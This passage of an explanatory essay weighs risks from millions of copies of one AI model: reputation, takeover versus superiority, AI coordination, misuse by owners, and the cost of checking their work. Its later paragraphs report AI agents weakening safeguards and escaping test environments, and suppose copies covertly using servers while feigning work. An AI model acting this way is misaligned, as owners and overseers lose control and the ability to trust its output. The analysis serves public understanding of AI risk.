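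Trust is a partial exception, because a reputation can spread to new copies. If one instance has given good medical advice for a year, that is evidence about every instance with the same weights, so a hospital has some reason to trust a new one. A serious mistake by one copy is likewise a reason to doubt them all, and a regulator could suspend every copy on the same day.

### Superiority and decisive power

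Lee takes seriously the claim that AIs will eventually outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, but rejects the stronger claim that a single AI will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. People often confuse the two claims. Specialised copies would make it easier for one system to master many tasks, but to take over, it would also have to overcome everyone who resisted.

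The number of fields in which the copies excel is a poor measure of the danger they pose. A group of copies could be better than people in 950 fields out of 1,000 and still be unable to defy them, if the other 50 included the work on electricity and chips that Richards argues AI depends on people to do. But a few skills, such as hacking and weapons design, might be enough for the group to do enormous damage.

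The copies' power also depends on what competitors have. If five companies each run 20 million specialists, none has much of an advantage over the other four. Lee and Drexler both expect a competitive economy of this kind. Karnofsky replies that such a balance won't protect people if all five companies' AIs coordinate against them. That would require AIs with different parent models and different training to work toward a shared aim, which is a much stronger assumption than that copies of one model share aims.

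As long as the copies do what their owner wants, their power belongs to the owner. Today, a government that wants to spy on its citizens needs thousands of people, some of whom may refuse or tell a newspaper. With 20 million obedient specialists, it would need far fewer people. The more loyal the copies were, the more dangerous a bad owner would be, so solving the problem of shared aims could increase this danger.

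The copies would have power of their own only if they acted without the owner's consent. Karnofsky suggests they might use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do their jobs. Nothing on that scale has happened, but agents have already acted against their owners' wishes in smaller ways. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. It also reports that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

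An owner may also lose control because there is too much work to check. Twenty million copies running day and night would do 480 million hours of work a day. If reviewing an hour of work took a person an hour, checking one hour in every thousand would take about 60,000 people on eight-hour shifts, and each could judge only the fields they knew. Most owners would probably have other copies do the checking, and would then have to trust those copies too.
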